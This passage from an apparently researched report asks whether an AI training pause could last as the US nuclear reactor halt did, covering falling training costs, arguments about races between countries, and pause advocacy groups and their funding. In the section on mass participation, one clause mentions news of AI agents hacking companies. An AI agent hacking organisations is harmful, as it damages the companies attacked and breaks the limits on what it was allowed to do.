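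Later in 2023 Heninger applied the nuclear case to AI. In Heninger's view, rules made nuclear power unprofitable while the rest of society carried on, though someone in 1978 who learned that the country would open no newly ordered reactor until 2023 might have expected a war or an economic collapse. Heninger thinks rules could do the same to the AI industry without a world government, because few companies make the most advanced chips and because money and talent would leave a field that couldn't use them.

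In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) used the same case as a warning. Barnett put the chance at 10 to 50 percent that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through restrictions with no fixed end. Governments could ban it outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could keep extending a temporary pause, as Germany did after announcing a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011. Or they could regulate it so strictly that the rules amounted to a ban, which is how Barnett sees US nuclear regulation.

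Barnett thinks a pause like this would deny people great wealth and cures for diseases. Keeping it up for more than a few decades might also require a global police state, because training gets steadily cheaper. Barnett suggested that developers might eventually train human-level AI with about 10^24 arithmetic operations, which cost around $1 million at the time. The largest training runs have since probably passed 10^26 operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

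One critic replied in the comments that a global police state was extremely unlikely, because people and governments would almost certainly rather abandon the pause. If so, the tyranny Barnett fears would be avoided, but only because the pause had failed. Another critic wanted lasting rules against unsafe systems rather than a ban on everything, and compared them to forbidding nuclear tests while allowing laboratory research. A third thought even a decades-long pause would be worthwhile if it offered a 20 percent chance of becoming 80 percent sure that AI was safe. Much of the disagreement is about how dangerous AI would be without a pause. Barnett expects ordinary training to make most AI systems ethical, and the critics mostly don't.

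Heninger and Barnett both wrote before governments began undoing the reactor halt in earnest. By 2026 six states had repealed their restrictions, so the halt no longer looks like an indefinite ban. Both writers also treated regulation as its main cause. If weak demand and cheap gas did more than regulation to prevent orders, as the evidence suggests, the case is weaker evidence on whether strict rules could hold back an industry that has money and customers.

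### A pause that never ends, or one that ends unnoticed

Barnett's main worry is a pause that nobody can end. Supporters of a pause have reason to fear the opposite, that it will end without anyone noticing. An expiry date and a clear way to approve safe models would make a pause easier to end, but opponents could also use the expiry date to let it lapse while its supporters are busy with other things.

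Both fears could come true at once. A treaty might stay in force and law-abiding companies might obey it for decades, while a secret government program used a modest number of chips to reach the forbidden capability. The reactor halt, by contrast, held in practice for decades even though federal law allowed companies to build reactors.

A reactor is also hard to hide. AI Impacts points out that people can tell early on when someone is building one, whereas a data center training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Opponents of a secret training run might never get the chance to object, whereas opponents of Diablo Canyon knew about the California legislature's vote to keep it open, even though they lost.

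Heninger theorizes that for a restriction to last, people must build an institution that survives for a generation, then persuade the next generation that it is worth keeping. The movement against nuclear power did badly by that standard. The halt lasted long enough for a new generation to grow up, but by 2025 public support for nuclear energy was close to its record high.

### Reactors and AI compared

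High costs helped prevent new reactor orders, but they don't stop an industry on their own. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that rate, the company would spend as much as the two Vogtle reactors cost in less than eleven months. The table compares the conditions that discouraged reactor orders with conditions in AI.

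| Condition | Reactors | Frontier AI in 2026 | Would it help to hold a pause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | About $35 billion for two reactors at Vogtle | Nearly $10 billion a quarter at one company | Only if investors lose confidence |
| Time to build | 15 years from contract to first reactor at Vogtle | Months for a training run, longer for a data center | Not much |
| Time to profit | Often no income until the plant runs | Sales can start soon after training | No |
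| Demand | Grew slowly after 1973, and gas plants could meet it | Buyers want more AI chips than manufacturers can supply | No, unless demand falls |
| Visibility | Obvious from the start of construction | Large data centers are visible, but their use is not | Partly |
| Foreign competition | A French reactor takes no customers from a US utility | A foreign model can compete anywhere | No, without an agreement |
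| Cost during a halt | Rose | Probably falls | No |

A pause that began with an investment slump would most resemble the reactor halt, because a lack of money and customers would sustain it. It could also end as soon as investors changed their minds. Utilities needed years to plan a reactor and get a license, so opponents of the 2000s revival had time to fight its subsidies. An AI company with idle chips could start a large training run much sooner.

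Foreign competition is the biggest difference between the reactor halt and an AI pause based on law. Barnett compares AI to tax havens, which have survived several attempts by governments to get rid of them because each country that becomes one gains from it. A country that developed advanced AI alone might gain far more. Heninger replies that research depends on clusters of skilled people, investors and reliable courts, which don't simply move abroad when one country regulates them. That is a fair point about inventing a technology, but Heninger also thinks that copying is much easier than inventing, and a trained AI model is software that someone can copy in full.

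### What a forbidden model would cost

The computing cost of a given AI capability falls for two reasons. Chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms and data let a model learn the same things with fewer operations. If the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today will cost, after *t* years,

$1 billion ÷ *g*^*t*.

If the cost of a $1 billion training run falls threefold a year, the run will cost about $4 million after five years, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. If the cost falls 1.5-fold a year, the run will still cost about $132 million. Far fewer organizations could spend that much on one run, and inspectors would be more likely to notice the chips it required.

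Most current estimates are at least as high as the faster of these two rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites yearly improvements of threefold in algorithms and 1.3-fold in chips, or 3.9-fold combined. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a range of twofold to sixfold for algorithms alone. Anson Ho's best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold, including improvements in the later stages of training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, gives an expected rate of about twentyfold for the following year.

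| Assumption | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after five years | Years until the cost is $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only chips improve | 1.3-fold | $270 million | 18 |
| Slow improvement | 1.5-fold | $132 million | 11 |
| Algorithms improve threefold, chips don't | 3-fold | $4 million | 4 |
| Algorithms and chips both improve | 3.9-fold | $1.1 million | 3.4 |
| Ho's best guess for algorithms and data | 10-fold | $10,000 | 2 |
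| MIRI's one-year expectation | 20-fold | $300 | 1.5 |

The figures in the last two rows are too uncertain to take literally. Ho notes that tenfold progress a year would imply a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, and finds this hard to believe because their designs are fairly similar. Ho's 80 percent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which would put the cost after five years anywhere from $31 million to about $3.

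The highest estimates also measure how fast others catch up with a capability that someone has already reached. Developers often catch up by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. In one early case, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger one's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. During a pause, there would be no model stronger than today's best to learn from. The highest estimates are therefore better evidence of how soon many people could train today's best models than of how soon someone could train a forbidden one.

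Even under the older threefold estimate, a violator would not have to wait long. Carlsmith uses a similar figure, with the computation needed halving every eight months. If the leading developer paused, a rival with a tenth of its computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

A related problem is that a fixed limit on the size of training runs would allow more capable models as training became more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a company that obeyed a $1 billion limit could do as much after five years as it could do today with $243 billion. Regulators would have to cut the limit to a third every year to keep capabilities where they were. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found such efficiency gains among models trained with similar amounts of computation, though its estimates of the yearly gain differed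 by a factor of 16.

An AI pause would need regular updating, which the reactor halt did not. Carlsmith suggests writing rules that tighten over time. Inspectors would also have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, since at threefold progress a year, a job that needed 10,000 chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Legislators could schedule the tighter limits in advance, but the rate of progress is so uncertain that someone would have to keep correcting the schedule, probably against the wishes of companies whose current work the next limit would outlaw.

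### Whether a pause would slow the fall in cost

A pause would probably slow the algorithmic progress that threatens it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that two changes could account for most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save a larger share of the computation in larger runs. At one small scale, a modern transformer needed about a sixth of the computation of an older design, and at a scale thirty times larger it needed about a twenty-sixth. If developers couldn't train larger models, these savings would stop growing.

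The evidence for this is thin. The researchers ran experiments of up to 10^18 operations and extrapolated the results to 10^23, 100,000 times as many. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

Researchers would also have less money and fewer chips for experiments, and many would change fields. Heninger and Carlsmith expect this to slow progress. But costs falling only 1.5-fold a year would be very slow progress. If chips kept improving 1.3-fold a year, staying at that rate would mean algorithms and data improved by only about 15 percent a year. To achieve that, a pause would have to shut down most AI research, not just the largest training runs.

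AI could keep research going with fewer people. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimates that AI labor has already roughly doubled the speed of AI research without a shortage of computing power holding it back. Davidson still thinks progress might slow greatly if training runs couldn't grow.

The recent jump in the performance of OpenAI's models may show what happens when research continues but large training runs don't. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the models' ability to predict text had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers the simple explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once and used computing power that had built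 up in the meantime.

gw presents this as a guess. If it is right, a pause that stopped only large training runs could end with a similar jump. Barnett predicted that governments would foresee such a jump and might keep extending the pause to avoid it. They might also face growing pressure to end it, as more companies realized what they could build with chips they already owned.

If most of the industry obeyed a pause, it seems reasonable to assume that training costs would fall by a factor of 1.5 to 3 each year. An organization with $10 million could then afford a training run that cost $1 billion at the start of the pause after about four to eleven years.

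### The case that an AI pause could last

The best argument for the analogy is that frontier AI still needs large, expensive equipment that few companies can make. Governments can count advanced chips more easily than they can control ideas. Blocking large training runs might also deprive developers of experience, as the lack of orders deprived reactor builders. Manufacturers usually cut costs by a fixed percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. Reactor builders did too, according to AI Impacts, until construction slowed and regulations tightened around 1970.

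Regulators might also sustain a pause out of caution. AI Impacts observes that regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well. An agency that had to approve each new AI model would have the same reason to refuse, even without pressure from activists.

Carlsmith questions the common belief that rival countries are bound to race. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligent AI first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. If the rival races, you probably should too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Let extinction be worth 0, a world led by your country 1, a world led by the rival *v*, and a shared world the average of the last two. Holding back is then better if

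0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 > 0.5,

which is true whenever *v* is above about 0.11. So your country should race only if it thinks a world led by its rival is worth less than about a ninth of a world it leads itself.

On these illustrative numbers, a pause could sustain itself once both sides trusted each other to keep it. But a government that doubted the danger would still race, and one that suspected its rival of cheating might too. The reactor halt didn't require this trust, because a utility could decide against a reactor without knowing what other utilities were doing.

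### The case that the analogy fails

The most serious objection is that a halt as effective as the one on reactors might not be enough for AI. Most risks from nuclear power grow with the number of reactors, so a country that builds two instead of two hundred avoids most of the added danger. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, one exception like Vogtle would defeat the purpose of the pause.

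Economic pressure also favored the reactor halt, but it would work against an AI pause. Utilities had lost interest in reactors before most of the obstacles to new orders were in place, and reactors became harder to build over time. AI companies now have customers and investors, and the longer a pause lasted, the easier it would be to train a forbidden model. Regulations would have to provide most of the restraint that high costs and cheap gas provided for reactors.

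The lesson also depends on which part of nuclear history a writer uses. Most of the works that Hatz reviewed draw on nuclear weapons, diplomacy or the early atomic age. Only one of Hatz's four categories concerns domestic safety regulation, and scholars in that group mostly treat agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as examples of how to oversee AI well. But Barnett cites US nuclear regulation as an example of how a ban can develop gradually. AI Impacts looked for technologies that people had resisted, so its cases can show that long halts are possible but not how often halts last.

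Hatz also reports two general problems with drawing lessons from nuclear history, which are that there is only one such history and that nobody can rerun it with one thing changed. But Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. The reactor halt is most useful to advocates of an AI pause for showing what wouldn't carry over. It lasted for decades with few defenders mainly because hardly anyone wanted to build reactors, and advocates can't count on a similar lack of interest in building AI.

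## Would advocates of an AI pause still be organized if it began to fail?

Some advocates would still be organized, but probably not many. The groups that want a pause are young and small, and many of their allies joined for other reasons. The groups also have nothing like the licensing hearings that have kept a few opponents of reactors busy for fifty years. A pause would therefore need people who can notice trouble without the support of a large movement.

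### The groups asking for a pause

PauseAI, founded by Joep Meindertsma in May 2023, is the main group trying to build a mass movement for a pause. It wants a treaty to stop the training of the most capable AI systems until people know how to control them. In mid-2025 PauseAI reported more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. In June 2026 it reported more than fifteen national groups and about 200 volunteer applications a month, achieved on less than $600,000 in three years. Its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year to survive and would run out of money in October.

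PauseAI's national chapters are becoming separate organizations that raise their own money. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, estimated that it costs about £100,000 a year to run, and it had no funding for the period after June 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month, and perhaps 100 more who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. PauseAI US, which has its own leaders and a small staff, claims more than 50 local groups in 25 states and 194 meetings with lawmakers. Most of these figures come from appeals for donations, and outsiders can't easily tell how many of the local groups are active.

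Other organizations work mainly through research and lobbying. In *Announcing*, Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger (2026) asked MIRI's supporters in June to press their representatives for an international halt.

Much more money has gone into elections. Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). That is over 130 times what PauseAI had ever spent. Its main rival, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives but reported no new donations in the third quarter (Hashim and Irwin, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, 2026). Grassroots groups were still very short of money in late November, according to Gates' *AI safety grassroots work needs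 funding and volunteers* (2026).

Opponents of reactors never had donors on this scale. But Public First Action wants safeguards, which may not include a pause, and its donors might stop giving once they had won those safeguards. A pause most like the reactor halt would begin with a slump in AI investment, which could also shrink the technology fortunes that supply some of this money.

The crowds are still small. The table uses PauseAI's own count for February and press reports for the rest. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) puts the November march at about 1,000 people, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, reports only hundreds. The San Francisco figures come from *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) and KQED's *‘Freeze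 AI Now’* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Protest | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| February | March past AI companies' offices, London | 300 |
| September 17 | Rally at a technology conference, San Francisco | About two dozen |
| October 20 | Rally outside OpenAI, San Francisco, part of a national walkout | About two dozen |
| November 21 | PauseAI march to Downing Street, London | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 |
| December 5 | March Against the Machines, London | Hundreds |

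The October walkout took place in 50 US cities and campuses. If each drew as few people as the rally outside OpenAI, about 1,200 took part nationwide, compared with at least 65,000 at the Washington march of May 1979. But the Clamshell Alliance went from 18 arrests to a rally of 18,000 in two years, so current turnout doesn't show how large the movement could become.

PauseAI's leaders have tried to guard against a split like the one at Seabrook. They draw on a model of how movements work by Bill Moyer, an organizer who had seen activists there become discouraged. A small paid team has replaced a leadership group of about twenty, and it can revoke a chapter's right to use the PauseAI name. It also promises to disown anyone who advocates violence. PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, faced questions after an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 (Goldman 2026, *Pause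 AI and Stop AI*). Such rules may prevent a split or a scandal, but they can't stop supporters from leaving if they think the danger has passed.

### Campaigns against data centers

Many people who protest about AI care more about jobs, privacy or the local water supply than about human extinction. During the October walkout, one sign outside OpenAI read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The organizer, Irreplaceable, had started only in August, and its founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and labor unions. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, most of which work mainly on other issues, such as climate change or the interests of nurses.

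Two groups that fought against nuclear reactors have joined these coalitions. Public Citizen, which once ran the Critical Mass project, was a partner in the walkout. The Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Ralph Nader founded, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did PauseAI, several unions and a group of Christian leaders.

Some of these allies don't ask for a pause. Pull The Plug, which organized the December march with Extinction Rebellion, objects to surveillance, misinformation, the use of copyrighted work and the spread of data centers. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* calls for regulation and more democratic oversight. PauseAI's leaders worry that the public will think they oppose technology in general. They still organized the February march with groups concerned about AI's present harms, and reported that many people who came because of those harms ended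 up supporting a pause.

Local opponents of data centers have the most in common with the people who fought individual reactors in the 1970s. They can often challenge a company's plans for land, water or electricity, and the industry takes them seriously enough that it has set up a political fund to defend data centers. But a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power supply or building somewhere else. An AI company that loses a site can also train the same model at another, whereas each canceled reactor left the country with one fewer.

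These campaigns also might not continue during a pause. If the pause came from a slump, companies would build fewer data centers and residents would have less to oppose. If it came from a law against training stronger models, companies might keep building data centers to run existing models, and local campaigns might continue too. But residents would have trouble spotting a forbidden training run inside a data center. Protest could also fade once data centers open, as it seems to have done near finished reactors.

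### What carries over from the reactor movement

Mass participation could disappear from the AI movement at least as easily as it did from the movement against reactors. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher warned of a more than 10 percent chance of human extinction within a decade (IBTimes UK, *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, 2026), and there was also news of AI agents hacking companies. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI UK within days. Two months later, no more than about 1,000 people came to its march. Many of them may live far from London, but signing up online is also a much weaker commitment than spending a night on a bus to Washington. Losing participants this way doesn't depend on local plants, since the crowds of 1979 left while utilities were still building reactors they had opposed.

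The survival of small expert groups is a weaker precedent for AI. Mothers for Peace has lasted because it can keep contesting Diablo Canyon's license, but no AI company needs a federal license that outsiders can challenge. Without hearings or a nearby plant to oppose, an AI group would have to rely on donations, as the Union of Concerned Scientists did. That organization thrived, but it shifted its priorities to climate change.

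Activists would probably also move to related causes, as many opponents of reactors moved to the nuclear freeze campaign, which had little to do with local plants. A pause on stronger models would leave the current ones in use, and activists could take up disputes over their effects on jobs, children and elections. Those who did would keep following AI, which might make them easier to call back than people who had left for another field. The reactor movement is a discouraging precedent, though, because its protests didn't recover after the freeze campaign declined.

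Legislators can easily rewrite a law while few people are watching, and this applies almost fully to an AI pause. In 1982 the US Senate nearly disabled California's nuclear moratorium with an amendment to a waste bill, and Illinois repealed its own moratorium in 2025 as part of a large energy package. Similarly, a clause in President Trump's 2025 budget bill would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. PauseAI's volunteers were among those who contacted their senators, and the Senate removed the clause by 99 to 1.

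That vote shows that people can notice a clause in a huge bill when the subject is in the news and many state officials object too. A limit on AI training would be easier to weaken after several quiet years, because the important details would be technical. Legislators could exclude reinforcement learning when counting training operations, and few people outside the field would see why it mattered. PauseAI has begun to teach volunteers the patient work needed to prevent this. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of one of its conferences, praises local organizers who repeatedly followed up with their representatives.

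Advocates also can't count on an accident to revive their movement. Chernobyl didn't revive US protest, even though about a hundred reactors were licensed in the United States and many Americans lived near one. An AI accident that hurt people everywhere at once might have a larger effect. But a secret training program could break the pause without causing any accident that the public would notice.

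### Ways to keep watch over a pause

Legislators could write the limits into law and require a review every year. This would cost little, but a fixed limit would allow more capable models as training becomes more efficient. The limit should therefore tighten on a schedule unless regulators decide otherwise. A yearly review would also give companies a regular chance to ask for a looser limit, probably at hearings few other people attend.

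The larger weakness is that legislators can repeal most laws their predecessors passed, and even laws voters approved, as Montana's legislature did. Hawaii put its restriction in the state constitution and still has it, which modestly supports putting an AI pause in a treaty or another form of law that is hard to change.

Donors could pay for a small permanent staff to read bills, follow technical developments and go to court. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service does such work with five employees for about $800,000 a year. AI specialists are expensive, so suppose an AI group needs $1 million. If it can safely spend 4 percent of its savings each year, it would need

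endowment = $1 million ÷ 0.04 = $25 million.

That is only slightly more than the $20 million that Public First Action raised in ten days in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute already holds part of a large 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin as an endowment, according to the institute's *Finances*.

An endowment would protect the staff from the loss of support that ended the Abalone Alliance's newspaper and salaries, but it would not make them powerful. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service fought the licensing changes of 1989 to 1992 in court and in Congress, and lost in both. The staff might also change their minds, or keep repeating an old argument because no member could make them stop. A pause law could help by giving outside groups the right to read inspection reports and contest exemptions. Those groups would then have regular work and legal standing, as Mothers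 for Peace does.

Governments must do some of the monitoring, because only they can inspect data centers and demand records of chip sales. An agency legally required to report on the pause would have to do so even if nobody asked. Reactor law offers a precedent, since the NRC must hold certain licensing hearings even if the public doesn't request them. But in 2026 Congress was considering how to streamline those hearings. A monitoring agency would also answer to politicians who may want the pause to end. It would cost far more to run than a charity, since it would need inspectors and probably foreign partners.

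Splitting the duty to monitor a pause among governments with different interests would make it harder for any one of them to drop it. Nevada, for example, acting out of self-interest, did more than the antinuclear movement to block the Yucca Mountain repository. Rival countries in an AI treaty would also have a selfish reason to watch one another.

Advocates could also list in advance the changes that should alarm them. For reactors, a good list would have included large new subsidies and electricity shortages. The subsidies came about two years before the first license application of the revival, and California's blackouts came about two years before the vote to keep Diablo Canyon open. For an AI pause, the list might include a cut in the inspectors' budget, a country's withdrawal, a new definition of training or a sudden improvement in models that are supposedly within the limit.

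The estimated cost of a forbidden training run would be one useful alarm. Suppose the run costs $1 billion when the pause begins, and the alarm sounds when the cost falls to $100 million. If costs fall threefold a year, the alarm sounds after about two years, and the cost reaches $10 million about two years later. If costs fall only 1.5-fold a year, each of these drops takes nearly six years. So if the estimates were roughly right, advocates would have some time to ask for tighter limits.

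A list of changes to watch for takes almost no effort to write, but it can miss the change that matters, and repeated false alarms would wear people out. Someone also has to check the list, and there must be people to alert. Horowitz Friedman and Bensinger announced AI StopWatch, where MIRI's supporters can read about new developments. PauseAI built a rapid-response system in the first half of 2026 and used it once, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

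### Whether a new threat would mobilize people again

All this may seem unnecessary if people will organize again when they need to, and there is some evidence that they do. Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest in 2023, and three years later the group gained tens of thousands of supporters in a single alarming month. Mothers for Peace's income rose more than tenfold once the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant was due to stay open. The antinuclear crowds of 1979 also seemed to appear suddenly.

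But the crowds of 1979 came through organizations that already existed. More than 200 of them sponsored the May march on Washington, which allowed its organizers to put it together in three weeks. PauseAI UK's surge was similar on a smaller scale. When the news broke, people could find a group that already had a director and three years of practice. A rally in San Francisco that same week drew about two dozen people, though it was on a Thursday morning.

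Opponents of new reactors in the 2020s had far fewer organizations to build on, and the threat of new reactors did not bring back the crowds. The rally at Lowell was tiny. It's hard to tell how much the lack of organizations mattered, because many Americans had also come to like nuclear power. If the public stopped worrying about AI, a standing organization couldn't save a pause by itself, and probably shouldn't be able to. But the people who still objected to reactors had few ways to find one another before legislators voted.

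The main difficulty is the time a dissolved movement would need to rebuild. Even with all its organizations, the anti-nuclear movement of 1979 needed 39 days after the Three Mile Island accident to bring a large crowd to Washington. California's legislature took less than a month to reverse the closure of Diablo Canyon, and Mothers for Peace raised most of its money after the vote. In June 2026, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the money the group could build a large and effective movement in under two years. If a dissolved movement took that long to rebuild, a company with idle chips could finish a forbidden training run well before the movement was ready.
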